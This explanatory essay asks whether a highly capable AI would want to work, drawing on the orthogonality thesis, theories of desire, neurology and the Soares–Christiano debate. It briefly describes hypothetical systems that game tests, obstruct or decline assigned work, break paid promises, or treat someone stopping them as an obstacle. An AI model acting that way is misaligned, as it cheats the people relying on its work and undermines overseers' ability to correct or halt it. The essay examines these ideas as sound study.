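# Would a highly capable AI want to work? Motivation and capability in machines

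## What wanting to work means for people and for machines

Motivation is whatever determines what someone does, out of all the things they can do, and how persistently they do it. Nobody can observe it directly, so psychologists infer it from what people report about themselves and how they behave. Machines that use artificial intelligence (AI) now do some of the work that people do for a living, which raises the question of whether a very capable machine would need a reason to work, as a person does, and what could serve as one.

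Suppose an AI system could do everything an accountant does in a month, including matching the ledger to the bank statements, posting the invoices, working out why travel costs doubled and explaining the increase to the boss. Would it want to? Current systems cannot yet do the whole job. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) on 160 bookkeeping tasks, each set among the files of an invented company at month-end. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average, but no model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks perfectly in all eight attempts. The top score is 71.5% on Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, a leaderboard with a different set of 100 tasks, and Mercor still writes that leading agents "cannot yet reliably close the books".

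The accountant-machine is still hypothetical, but no longer far-fetched. The scores measure capability, which is what a system can do when someone directs it at a task. They don't show whether any of the nine models would do the bookkeeping if it could do something else instead.

The question arises easily because ability and desire often go together in people. People practise what they like, and they tend to like what they are good at. An accountant spent years qualifying, so it's reasonable to infer that something made those years seem worthwhile. Even in people, though, being able to do a job doesn't always mean wanting to do it. A retired accountant can still close a set of books but may hope never to see another one. In a survey that the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, almost two-thirds of accountants named the automation of routine tasks as the biggest benefit of AI.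 They earn their living partly by being good at these tasks, yet they seem glad to hand them over, though they may just be glad of the extra time.

### Why people work

Most people work for pay, and they weigh it against the hours and effort the work takes. People usually find effort unpleasant in itself. Some also find the task interesting and would do some of it for free. A job also brings standing among colleagues and neighbours. People may work out of duty too, because a client is relying on the accounts, for example, or because they promised. Fear of losing the job can keep people working when none of these other motives would. In the same survey, 37% of the accountants were anxious about how AI would affect job stability.

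Any one person has a mix of these reasons, and they can interfere with each other. For example, a large payment sometimes weakens the interest someone already had in a task.

Several of the things that affect whether people want to work depend on facts about human beings that need not hold for a machine. Pay matters because people need food and housing. Hours matter because people have limited time and other things to do with it. The fear of dismissal is mostly the fear of losing the pay. Standing matters because humans are a social species. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that one might expect an intelligent alien to care about food, injury or perhaps its reputation, because it would have evolved, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. His example is a machine whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains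 of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

Interest and duty depend less clearly on having a body. Nothing obvious prevents a system without hunger or a lifespan from wanting to keep a ledger well for its own sake, or from holding to a rule that it finishes whatever it accepts. But it would have that interest or rule only if something in how people built the system produced it.

A machine without needs lacks most of the human reasons for working, but it may also lack the human reasons for stopping, such as tiredness and the wish to be somewhere else. People who conclude that it would sit idle overlook this second possibility.

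### Three meanings of "want"

Part of the difficulty is that the word "want" is ambiguous. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, retells a story from the philosopher Justin Gosling. Gosling has worked all morning and longs to go for a walk in the country. A note arrives from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed and depends on his company. With a sinking heart, Gosling goes to see him. He would say that he did not want to go at all. A listener might reply that he was free to take the walk and chose the visit, so he must have wanted the visit more.

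Heathwood thinks both are right, because "want" has two senses. One is a felt desire, which he calls desire in the genuine-attraction sense. The prospect appeals to the person, who looks forward to it with some enthusiasm. People can voluntarily do things they don't want to do in this sense. The other is what he calls behavioural desire, a disposition to act so as to bring something about. In this sense, people cannot voluntarily do something they don't want to do, because choosing to do it shows that they wanted to.

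Watching a machine work would not settle whether it could feel desire, because that is a question about experience. Philosophers also disagree about how much the feeling matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports Galen Strawson's view that desire requires consciousness, which would mean that a machine with no experience wants nothing, however hard it works. The most widely held theory instead treats dispositions to act as the only essential feature of desire. Pettit's *Desire* (1998) likewise describes an account on which a desire is whatever combines with belief to produce action, whether or not any particular feeling goes with it.

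In its simplest form, the purely behavioural view counts too many dispositions as wants. A woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter, but that doesn't mean she wants to. One common repair, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is to require that the agent be disposed to take whatever actions it believes will bring the outcome about. The AI-risk researcher Nate Soares proposes a similar test that doesn't mention belief. In his essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. If it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself back in, people would start to talk about its goals, even with no theory of what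 was going on inside it. This test correctly implies that the woman doesn't want to stutter, because she doesn't look for new ways to stutter when something prevents it.

This is wanting in the behavioural sense, and the rest of this report uses "want" and "prefer" in that sense except when discussing experience. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees. For example, a chess program steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays, but only within a game of chess.

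Behavioural wanting can be no more than a disposition to act. Heathwood discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees switched off, though he has no interest in the music or the news. A machine that reconciled every unreconciled account it came across might be more like this man than like a keen accountant. If Heathwood is right that only felt attraction bears on how well someone's life goes, the machine's persistence would not be evidence that the work was good for it.

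The third meaning is pursuing something as a means to something else. Many people file a tax return every year, even if they have to hunt for lost receipts and put up with a crashing website. Bostrom uses this example to warant caution about the word "drives" for machines, because it suggests an inner urge that people sometimes resist through willpower, and nobody would normally say that people have a drive to fill out tax forms. They do it because trouble with the tax office would interfere with nearly everything else they care about. This looks just like behavioural wanting while the tax exists, but it would stop if the tax were abolished.

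A single desire can fit more than one of these descriptions. Heathwood mentions a father who very much wants to see top grades on his son's report card. The grades may matter to him only for what they lead to, but they still delight him.

### Willingness and compliance

An agent given a task may be eager, indifferent, reluctantly compliant, or determined to refuse. An agent is willing if it is disposed to do the task when it has a real option to decline, and compliant if it does the task when told to, whatever it would have chosen freely. A worker who does as she is told has shown that she is compliant, but to learn whether she is willing, someone has to give her a real option to decline.

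Heathwood's account of behavioural desire defines the strength of a desire by choices, so one way to test an agent's desire to work is to offer it five options, see which it takes, then withdraw that one and see what it takes next. A machine's options might include reconciling a ledger, writing a poem, and stopping. An eager agent picks the ledger even though it could stop without penalty. It would give something up to keep the task, and it returns to the task after an interruption. An indifferent agent's choice depends on trifles such as which option is listed first, so reversing the list reverses the choice. A reluctant complier works while the instruction stands and leaves when it can do so without penalty. It may also do only enough to pass inspection, which can be tested by comparing the work it knows someone will check with the work it thinks nobody will. An agent set on refusing declines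 even when it loses something by declining. Its refusal can look like inability, but seeing whether the same skill appears in another task helps tell them apart.

Gosling doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. He had a free alternative and made the visit anyway, which counts as willing, yet he was hardly eager. If a second note had said that the friend had cheered up, Gosling would have gone for his walk, while an eager visitor would still have visited. So it helps to vary the reason for a task as well as the alternatives to it.

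Assistants raise a further complication, which a remark of Derek Parfit's illustrates. Two friends are planning a day together, and one says that he doesn't want them to do what he wants; he wants them to do what she wants. A machine whose only aim was to do what its user asked would be in a similar position. It would look indifferent if offered a free choice between ledgers and poems, but once the user had picked ledgers, it might work through every obstacle to get them done. It seems right to call this agent indifferent to the task but eager to fulfill the request. An experiment that measured only its preferences between tasks would miss that eagerness.

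It can also be hard to say when declining is a real option. An employee with a mortgage is formally free to resign.

### Goals and utility functions

Philosophers and AI researchers describe these differences more exactly by distinguishing final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help to achieve another goal. If a woman takes an extra Saturday shift to pay for a flight to see her sister, seeing her sister is the final goal. The shift, the money and the flight are instrumental goals, each serving the next. If her sister sends her a ticket, she no longer needs the shift to pay for the flight, although the shift itself hasn't changed. She may still go in if she also enjoys the work, because the same thing can be both a final and an instrumental goal.

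A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent ranks higher. Say that the woman ranks three outcomes:

- she works the shift and makes the trip (best)
- she spends a quiet weekend at home
- she works the shift and the trip falls through (worst)

If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, the utility of the quiet weekend is the chance of the trip at which she would be indifferent between taking the shift and staying at home. If that chance is 40%, the weekend has a utility of 0.4, because the shift then has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. So she should take the shift whenever the trip is more than 40% likely to happen. The mathematics behind this goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in 1944 that if an agent's preferences are orderly enough, they determine how strongly it prefers one thing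 to another.

The numbers record a ranking and involve no feelings, and the definition doesn't give work any value. In this example, the shift ranks where it does only because of the trip. A different utility function could rank balanced books or counted sand highest. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goals could be, would allow a brilliant accountant to have either goal.

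### How a language model is made and used

Developers shape a language model's behavior by training it, not by writing a utility function into it. The model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and developers first train it to predict text. Given a passage from a book or web page, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across an enormous amount of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it has no settled habit of doing what people ask. Developers instill that habit in post-training. They train the model on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the algorithm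 adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called "reward", but it is not a payment to the model. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had stepped up their use of two methods, practice inside imitations of apps and lessons from human experts. Post-training also gives the model its usual persona, the character it plays in its answers, which is by default a helpful assistant.

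When people use the model, its weights normally stay fixed and the prompt directs its work. The prompt is the text the model receives, typically standing instructions from a developer followed by a user's request. For longer jobs, software runs the model in a loop in which the model writes a call to a tool, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Benchek and colleagues gave their models 91 tools, including ones for handling files, spreadsheets, mail and accounting software, and allowed up to 500 steps and 5 million tokens per task. How long a model keeps working depends partly on this software. When they lifted the token limit for three of the models, scores fell slightly, apparently because without a visible budget the models kept exploring past their best answer instead of committing to it. The model computes nothing between prompts,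 so any piece of work has to be started by a user or by software that someone has set up to send the next prompt.

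## Why ability does not determine what a system wants

The models in the bookkeeping tests started work because software sent them a prompt. Suppose engineers improved one of them until it closed the books perfectly every month. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a reason not to infer that the model would begin to care about the books or become too clever to bother with them.

### The thesis and its roots in Hume

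Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, on which nearly every point represents a possible agent. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, and much of the later argument is about whether it's too narrow. He allows some exceptions. A machine that could alter itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would soon make itself less intelligent. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an agent may need some minimum processing power before a goal can guide its decisions.

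Bostrom borrows an illustration from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to show how easily people misjudge alien motives. Covers of pulp science fiction magazines used to show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if any creature would find her attractive. Whether she is attractive depends on the mind of whoever is looking. Whether work is satisfying likewise depends on the worker as much as the task. An accountant may find it worthwhile to untangle a muddled ledger, but a different mind might not.

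The idea is older than computers. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critical paper on how researchers talk about human-level AI, quotes this line alongside Bostrom's thesis. Hume thought that beliefs don't move anyone to act without some desire. If an accountant discovers that the bank balance is £900 short, whether she stays late to find the money depends on whether she cares about accuracy, her client, or keeping her job. Reasoning can still change what she does. If she works out that the bank made the error, she can ring the bank and go home. But on Hume's view, she could not have come to want a correct ledger by reasoning from the facts alone.

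Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) write in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across the whole range of mental work, would use its intelligence to achieve its goals and would not conclude that they were pointless. They add that it would not develop good goals just by getting smarter.

Philosophers still dispute Hume's account, so Bostrom avoids relying on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate people by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent and never form those beliefs. Engineers might also build a system in which nothing functions as a belief or a desire, and it could still pursue whatever goal they had chosen.

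### What the thesis leaves open

The word "orthogonality" overstates the claim. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the name a poor choice because arguments like Bostrom's show only that almost any combination of intelligence and motivation is logically and physically possible. Some combinations can still be more likely than others. Companies build AI systems to sell, and a model that refused to do bookkeeping would be hard to sell to accountants, however capable it was. So someone can accept the thesis and still strongly expect that the first machine able to replace an accountant will do the accounts when asked, an expectation based on how its makers trained it.

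The thesis also doesn't imply that every capable system has a goal, because each point on Bostrom's graph represents an agent that already has one. A satellite navigation unit, for example, can find the fastest route to any address in the country without having a destination of its own.

It also doesn't follow that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked. Bostrom makes this point in a footnote about superintelligent systems, which are far more capable than any person. He did expect a machine with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, to be easier to build than one with humanlike values. Language models have made that expectation look doubtful, because they learn from human writing and pick up many human dispositions before anyone gives them a particular job.

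A machine's motives can still be predictable, and Bostrom gives three ways to predict them. Someone who knows what goal competent designers intended a machine to have can predict that it will pursue that goal. If engineers copied a particular person's brain in software, the copy might inherit that person's motives. The third way is instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to share some instrumental goals, which a later section covers.

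### One planner with three utility tables

A small example shows how the same ability can serve opposite goals. A program has a set of monthly accounts in front of it and four options. For each option it has estimated the chance, *p*, that the accounts will be finished by Friday. If it declines the job, for instance, *p* is 10%, because somebody else might still get round to them. It then calculates the expected utility of each option,

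*p* × (utility of finished accounts) + (1 − *p*) × (utility of unfinished accounts),

and takes the option with the highest total. The last three columns give the totals for three different utility functions.

| Option | Chance of finished accounts | Finished = 1, unfinished = 0 | Finished = −1, unfinished = 0 | Finished = 5, unfinished = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do them carefully | 90% | 0.9 | −0.9 | 5 |
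| Pass them to a colleague | 70% | 0.7 | −0.7 | 5 |
| Rush them | 60% | 0.6 | −0.6 | 5 |
| Decline | 10% | 0.1 | −0.1 | 5 |

The program does the accounts carefully if finished accounts are worth 1 to it, and declines if they are worth −1. Its estimates and search are identical in both cases, and it needs to know just as much about bookkeeping to see that careful work is its worst option as to see that it is its best. Laziness doesn't explain the refusal either. Passing the accounts to a colleague would take hardly any effort, but the program that declines ranks that below rushing the job itself, because a colleague is more likely to finish them.

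When every outcome is worth 5, the program has no reason to choose one option over another. Raising every value to 500 wouldn't change this, because only differences between outcomes affect the ranking. Its choice then depends on how the programmer chose to break ties. If the code takes the first option on the list, and that option is careful work, the program will do careful accounts every month and look conscientious. If the programmer makes finished accounts worth 5.01, careful work scores 5.009 and declining scores 5.001. The program still does careful accounts, but now because that option scores higher.

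An improved planner might find that asking the client for a missing bank statement would raise the chance of finished accounts to 98%. The worker would then ask at once. The refuser has no use for that finding, but better planning might also show that nobody else can step in if it declines late on Thursday, which lowers the chance from 10% to 1%. The extra ability makes the worker more reliable and the refuser more obstructive, while the indifferent program gets better forecasts of outcomes it ranks equally.

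Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry for AI researchers, uses a thought experiment to argue that a bizarre goal is no harder to pursue intelligently than a sensible one. If somebody offered humanity goods of overwhelming importance in exchange for paperclips, people would have to work out how many paperclips a given plan would yield and how to find a better plan. These are factual questions, and people would still harvest food in the meantime. They would want paperclips only for the reward, but the answers would be the same for an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake. The entry concludes, in the weak form of its thesis, that such an agent is possible.

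Ability and motivation look easy to separate in the planner because its utility function is a separate part that the programmer can swap. Language models and brains have no such part, which raises the question of whether ability and motivation ever vary independently in people.

### People who can act but don't start

Some people with damage to the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain that help to start and select actions, keep their intellectual abilities but lose the motivation to act on their own. Neurologists call this condition auto-activation deficit. In *Pure Psychic Akinesia with Bilateral Lesions of Basal Ganglia*, Laplane, Baulac and colleagues (1984) described three patients who had recovered from brain illness caused by toxins. They had normal intellectual capacities and at most mild problems with movement, yet they did almost nothing when left alone. They became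 active when somebody prompted them. Scans showed damage on both sides of the brain, mainly in a part of the basal ganglia called the globus pallidus.

In another case from the neurological literature, a man stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawnmower, unable to begin mowing. He started moving as soon as his son told him to. He knew how to mow, and nothing was wrong with his arms or legs.

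*Disconnecting Force from Money* (Schmidt et al., 2008) compared how hard 13 patients with auto-activation deficit and 13 unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease squeezed a handgrip. The two groups performed alike when they were told how hard to squeeze. In another task, squeezing harder won more money, and the amount at stake varied. The patients with Parkinson's squeezed harder for larger sums, but the patients with auto-activation deficit did not. Yet their skin conductance, which rises with arousal, responded to the money about as much as in the Parkinson's group. They seemed to recognize that one sum was better than another without squeezing harder for it.

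If intelligence alone were enough to make someone act, these patients would not be so inactive. Their normal test results are less surprising given that an examiner asks for each answer. The tests measure what the patients can do under direction, as the bookkeeping tests did for the language models.

The comparison with machines is limited in three ways. The patients acquired their knowledge over decades of normal motivation, so their cases show that ability can outlast motivation, but not whether anything could become intelligent without it. They also retain some motivation, since they still respond to requests and two of Laplane's three had repetitive habits resembling compulsions. Finally, a language model sits idle between prompts because its makers never gave it a way to start by itself, not because it lost one.

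### Whether a wiser agent would see what is worth doing

Moral realists think that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone wants. If so, perhaps a sufficiently capable agent would discover what was worth doing, as it might discover the laws of physics, and then do it. The forum post *How Many Philosophers Accept the Orthogonality Thesis?* calls the extreme version of this idea the "heterogonality thesis", which holds that any possible agent with enough intelligence would pursue the same motivations.

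In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) sets out three conditions under which sufficient intelligence would ensure that a machine keeps a promise, such as one to finish somebody's accounts. There must be an objective fact that it ought to keep the promise, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn that fact, and any such agent that knows the fact must act on it. Philosophers dispute all three conditions, and if any one fails, the machine could break its promise without making a mistake in its planning. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it is true but thinks it deserves some probability.

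The last requirement seems doubtful in people. An employee can sincerely believe that she ought to finish a report tonight but watch television instead. Philosophers who think that moral judgements always motivate can reply that she had some motivation to finish the report but wanted to watch television more. They may be right, but if other desires can outweigh that motivation in her, a sufficiently strong goal could outweigh it in a machine. This is one of the possibilities that Bostrom used to avoid relying on Hume.

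Bostrom defends his thesis mainly by limiting it to intelligence, since full rationality may require more. He uses an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man might still be superb at planning, including at scheduling painful events for Tuesdays. In the same way, a machine might fail to recognise moral facts and still plan better than everyone else.

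*The Domain of Orthogonality*, another forum post, rejects this defence. It argues that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph, because most combinations of high intelligence and bad goals would be impossible. The disagreement depends on whether moral understanding comes with other abilities. A machine that could do everything a moral philosopher does could certainly write out the moral arguments. The realists' view also requires that understanding those arguments would motivate the machine, and skill at planning doesn't obviously guarantee that.

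The realist's conclusion would also be of little help to an employer. A machine that wanted to do whatever was objectively worth doing might refuse to hide a client's fraud, which most people would welcome, but it might also neglect an honest client's receipts to work on malaria instead.

Häggström credits the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong with suggesting that one could count the sets of goals an agent might settle on if its goals changed over time. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could settle on almost any set, and if the Tall Order holds, on only one. Between these extremes, there might be a moderate number of stable sets, which would give designers a limited choice of goals.

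### Whether a capable agent would revise its goals

A machine might change its mind about its goals just by thinking about them, whether or not morality is objective. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) think that people who worry about superintelligent AI overlook this because they use "intelligence" in two senses. When these people argue that machines could escape human control, they mean general intelligence, which covers everything people can think about. When they argue that intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at achieving one's goals. A machine with general intelligence could also ask whether its goals were good.

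Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent system whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI readily suppose that it would think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or realise that it can't win if somebody switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. They think any line between the thoughts it can have and the thoughts it can't is arbitrary.

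Häggström replies that being able to consider a claim is different from being able to conclude that it's true. Anybody can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and intelligence makes people less likely to conclude that it is. The Go player can consider whether keeping a promise is better, other things being equal, but by "better" it means only "wins more games". If keeping the promise doesn't change the number of wins, the Go player will conclude that it isn't better.

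A system also needs a standard for choosing between goals, and the one it has is its present goal. If the program that refuses to do accounts considered valuing finished accounts instead, it would keep its present goal, because changing would lead it to finish more accounts, which it currently ranks as bad. The worker keeps its goal because changing would lead it to finish fewer accounts, which it ranks as bad. The indifferent program has no reason to change its goal or to keep it.

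This reply is convincing for agents with a fixed utility function, but it partly assumes that stable final goals are possible. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip-maximising machine couldn't move beyond its narrow outlook, Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had that goal. He later admits that this answer is somewhat circular because of that assumption. He also doubts that people have clear final goals, and attributes much of human soul-searching to confusion about them. A language model may be more like a confused person than like the Go player. But even a confused person, when she reflects, judges some of the things she cares about by others, so a machine with no inclination towards work would need some other inclination that gave it a reason to work.

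*Unsocial Intelligence* suggests redefining intelligence to include the ability to determine which goals are worth pursuing. On this definition, a machine that counts sand brilliantly might not be intelligent. This is a reasonable way to use the word, but it does little to answer whether a highly capable AI would want to work. A machine could do a company's accounts perfectly and be bad at choosing goals, and its employer would still want to know what it was going to do.

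Some machines would have a reason to change their final goals even by Häggström's standard. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes agents that do so to make others trust them. Suppose a client would pay a paperclip maximiser in advance to do its accounts. The fee would buy 10 paperclips, and the work would use up resources worth 3. Once the machine has the money, it does better to skip the work and keep all 10. The client foresees this and doesn't hire it, so the machine gets nothing. If the machine rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise is worse than losing 3 paperclips, and the client can see the change, it gets the job and ends up with 7 paperclips. That is better than none by its old goal, so it should make the change, even though it will then value keeping promises for their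 own sake.

The change depends on intelligence, because a less intelligent machine wouldn't see the advantage. It also depends on the number and strength of its rivals. An agent much more powerful than everyone else doesn't need others to trust it, so it can keep its original goal. With a few strong rivals, it would probably make some changes. Among many equally matched competitors, Miller and colleagues think it would give up almost all of its original goal, and that the survivors might end up wanting nearly the same things. They therefore distinguish two orthogonality theses. The strong one holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal in any environment. The weak one holds that almost every such combination is possible in some environment. Their examples count against the strong thesis but not the weak one.

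The weak thesis is enough to show that a machine able to do a job would not necessarily want to do it. But the example of the client counts against the view that goals and ability are unrelated, because in that example a cleverer machine acquires a new reason to work.

### Whether intelligence can be separated from values

A more radical objection is that ability and values are not separate parts. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum essay, makes a mild version of this objection, crediting Jessica Taylor's "obliqueness thesis". Some of what people call values depends on how they understand the world, so it changes as they understand more. For example, an accountant who wants to do right by "the company" may learn that the owners, the staff and the pensioners have opposing interests. Doing right by the company is then no longer a single goal, and she has to work out what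 she was loyal to.

The essay goes further and argues that a simple fixed goal is unlikely to survive among agents that compete and improve themselves. This could be right about which goals would become common, but it would not make other goals impossible. AI systems also compete largely for customers, who want work such as accounting done.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the fullest version of the objection. He argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living things because both helped them survive. An animal spits out a bitter berry because the taste both signals that the berry may be poisonous and gives the animal a reason to reject it. Values also guide an animal's attention. Without them, an intelligent agent would have far too many possible sequences of events to examine, which AI researchers call the frame problem. Even chess, with about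 30 possible moves on each of about 60 turns, has 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. Heylighen concludes that a machine that pursued only one goal could never be intelligent enough to pursue it across the real world.

He thinks the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. In his view, a model asked to maximise paperclip production may suggest new alloys, but it won't suggest using people as raw material, because such a plan would be a very implausible continuation of the text.

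An agent needs some way to ignore nearly everything, but what it should ignore depends on what it's trying to do. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining anything like 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, because they estimate which positions are promising. Programmers have adapted the same methods to losing chess, a variant in which each player tries to get rid of all their own pieces. The search works as before, but the estimates change completely. This shows that having a filter for relevance doesn't commit an agent to any particular final goal. A single-minded machine might still fail to cope with the real world, which is far messier than a chessboard.

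Heylighen's point about language models is stronger, since nobody trains one on facts alone. But human writing contains many sets of values, and a model that can continue a crime novel has to predict the murderer as well as the detective. Heylighen himself observes that models' answers seem to imply different and even inconsistent values, depending on the prompt. Learning from text therefore leaves a model able to produce several characters, and it takes further training or a prompt to favour one.

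Heylighen and Bostrom are closer on the question of work than their disagreement suggests. Heylighen writes that knowing how to solve given problems does not imply having autonomous goals, and he thinks current AI systems take their goals from their users. He expects no drive for survival or power, because natural selection didn't shape these systems. But he also describes reinforcement learning as a kind of selection. If developers count finished tasks as successes, this selection would tend to produce a disposition to finish tasks.

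## Whether long and difficult tasks require a system to want something

If the orthogonality thesis is right, a capable system could have almost any goal, but it might still need to have one. A satellite navigation unit can plan a route without wanting to go anywhere, but planning takes seconds and a person does the driving. Nate Soares argues, in the 2023 essay that supplied the behavioural test of wanting, that a system able to finish longer and harder jobs will behave as though it wants something.

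When Soares wrote, language models were bad at long tasks, such as a large, novel engineering project or a series of books whose early volumes foreshadow the later ones. They also showed little sign of wanting anything, and some people thought the researchers who had predicted machines with goals should admit they were wrong. Soares replied that the models' lack of wants and their failure at long tasks were "more-or-less the same fact". He expected wanting to increase as the models improved.

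### Why a plan is not enough

Suppose a company gives an AI system six months to replace its accounting software. The system has to find out how the staff use the old software, build something better, move ten years of records across and satisfy the auditors. It can't know at the start everything it will need to know. The bank may change its data format in March, the old records may be full of duplicates, and the only person who understands the payroll may resign.

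If each of about 120 working days could turn out in only two ways, and each way called for different next steps, a plan that covered every possibility would have 2¹²⁰ branches, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶. A system that looks each morning at what has happened and then decides what to do makes only 120 decisions, because the project follows just one branch. Soares adds that a surprise sometimes forces people to rethink the whole problem. A complete plan would have to include that rethinking for every possible surprise, most of which will never happen.

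A system that decides as it goes needs a way to tell which next step is best. If it responded to the duplicates with a general study of data quality and to the bank's change with a history of file formats, the company would still be using the old software in month seven. Small lapses also add up. If the system has a 2% chance each day of drifting onto another project and never returns once it does, its chance of still being on task after 120 days is 0.98¹²⁰, or about 9%. If it catches and corrects 19 out of 20 lapses, the daily risk falls to 0.1% and the chance of staying on task rises to about 89%.

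Success over a long period requires something that keeps returning to the same target, and this is all Soares means by wanting. He thinks it is almost true by definition that long-term success requires wanting, though he allows that a system can be partly goal-directed.

Soares also claims that the target need not be the one the system's makers trained it to pursue. He uses evolution as an example. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them. Pursuing these usually led to descendants, so aliens watching might have concluded that people were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. The difference became clear once people invented birth control. One commenter doubted that careful aliens would have made this mistake, because an Egyptian papyrus from about 1850 BCE already contains recipes for contraceptives. Even so, the example shows how a want can match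 a training target for a long time without being the same thing. Developers who trained a system on software projects that passed their tests might get one that wanted to pass tests, and they would notice only when it found a way to pass them without working software.

Soares admits that he gives even less argument for this claim than for the first. This claim also makes his essay a warning, because a system that is good at getting around obstacles might treat a person who tries to stop it as another obstacle.

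### Wants that a prompt can change

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments. He agreed that more powerful systems would be more likely to want things, but thought Soares had overstated the connection with long tasks. His objection starts from the difference between working out how to achieve an outcome and wanting it. A system might give excellent answers when asked which action would best get the new accounting software finished. To learn whether it wants the software finished, the company could ask which action would best keep the old software running. If the answers are just as good, the system is applying its planning skill to whatever question it is asked. If it keeps steering the company towards the new software, it wants the new software in a sense the company should worry about.

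Language models could already suggest ways around obstacles when a user asked. Christiano argued that if this counts as wanting, users can change what a model wants by changing the prompt. The usual arguments that AI is dangerous depend on AI having wants that people can't control or test for. He thought much of the force of Soares's essay came from switching between these two meanings of "want".

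A commenter who broadly shared Soares's view answered that a want is still a want if the user can change it. He said the essay claims only that ability at long tasks goes with wanting, and that whether people can see and control the wants is a separate question. Christiano replied that it would then be clearer to say that language-model agents already pursue goals, and that it would be increasingly scary if more competent agents pursued goals that conflict with people's. The commenter said this was almost exactly what he already told people.

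Another commenter asked why the company couldn't just consult the model at every step. Under this approach, a person reviews each hour of work and rates how much it seems to help the six-month project, and developers train the model on those ratings. The model would have a reason to choose actions that look good to the reviewer, but not to care about how the project turns out in month six. But the reviewer may not recognise the best action, so the project may take longer or fail.

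Soares had already considered a machine that only gives advice. He argued that if someone asks it for a complete plan for a hard task, it will run out of memory, recommend running another planner, or ask its user to come back with fresh observations at every step. Either way, people end up relying on a planner that responds to events as they happen, and they still have to make sure it is safe. This is a good reason to be careful about an adviser whose next step nobody can check. It doesn't show that the adviser wants the project to succeed, since it could give good advice every day without caring how it turned out.

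### What a chess program does when the board is gone

A chess program makes excellent long-term plans, but it does nothing if its opponent flips the board over or refuses to move its pieces. One critic of Soares argued that if such a program wants to win, then knowing that a system wants something is almost no help in predicting what it will do in the wider world, and if the program doesn't want to win, then a system can plan far ahead without wanting anything.

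Soares accepts that the program has a limited kind of want. It overcomes every obstacle that it can represent, but it can't represent a person walking off with the board. Programmers could add to its search a position in which somebody takes the board away, score that position as a loss, and add a move that prevents it. The same search would then choose that move, even though the program would have no new desire.

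The chess program is a poor guide to a system that spends six months replacing a company's accounting software. That system has to deal with banks, auditors and people who resign, so it needs a broad picture of the world, which will probably include the possibility that the company cancels the project. But in the chess example, the programmers also had to score the missing board as a loss. A system could foresee the cancellation and treat it as the end of the job rather than as a loss.

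### Pursuing a goal without being governed by it

Another reply to Soares is that a system can be able to pursue goals without having a goal of its own. Goal pursuit might work like a subroutine, a part of a program that runs only when another part calls it. A person can spend a weekend determined to finish a jigsaw without organising her life around jigsaws. An assistant could likewise pursue whatever its user asked for and then stop, without any larger plan.

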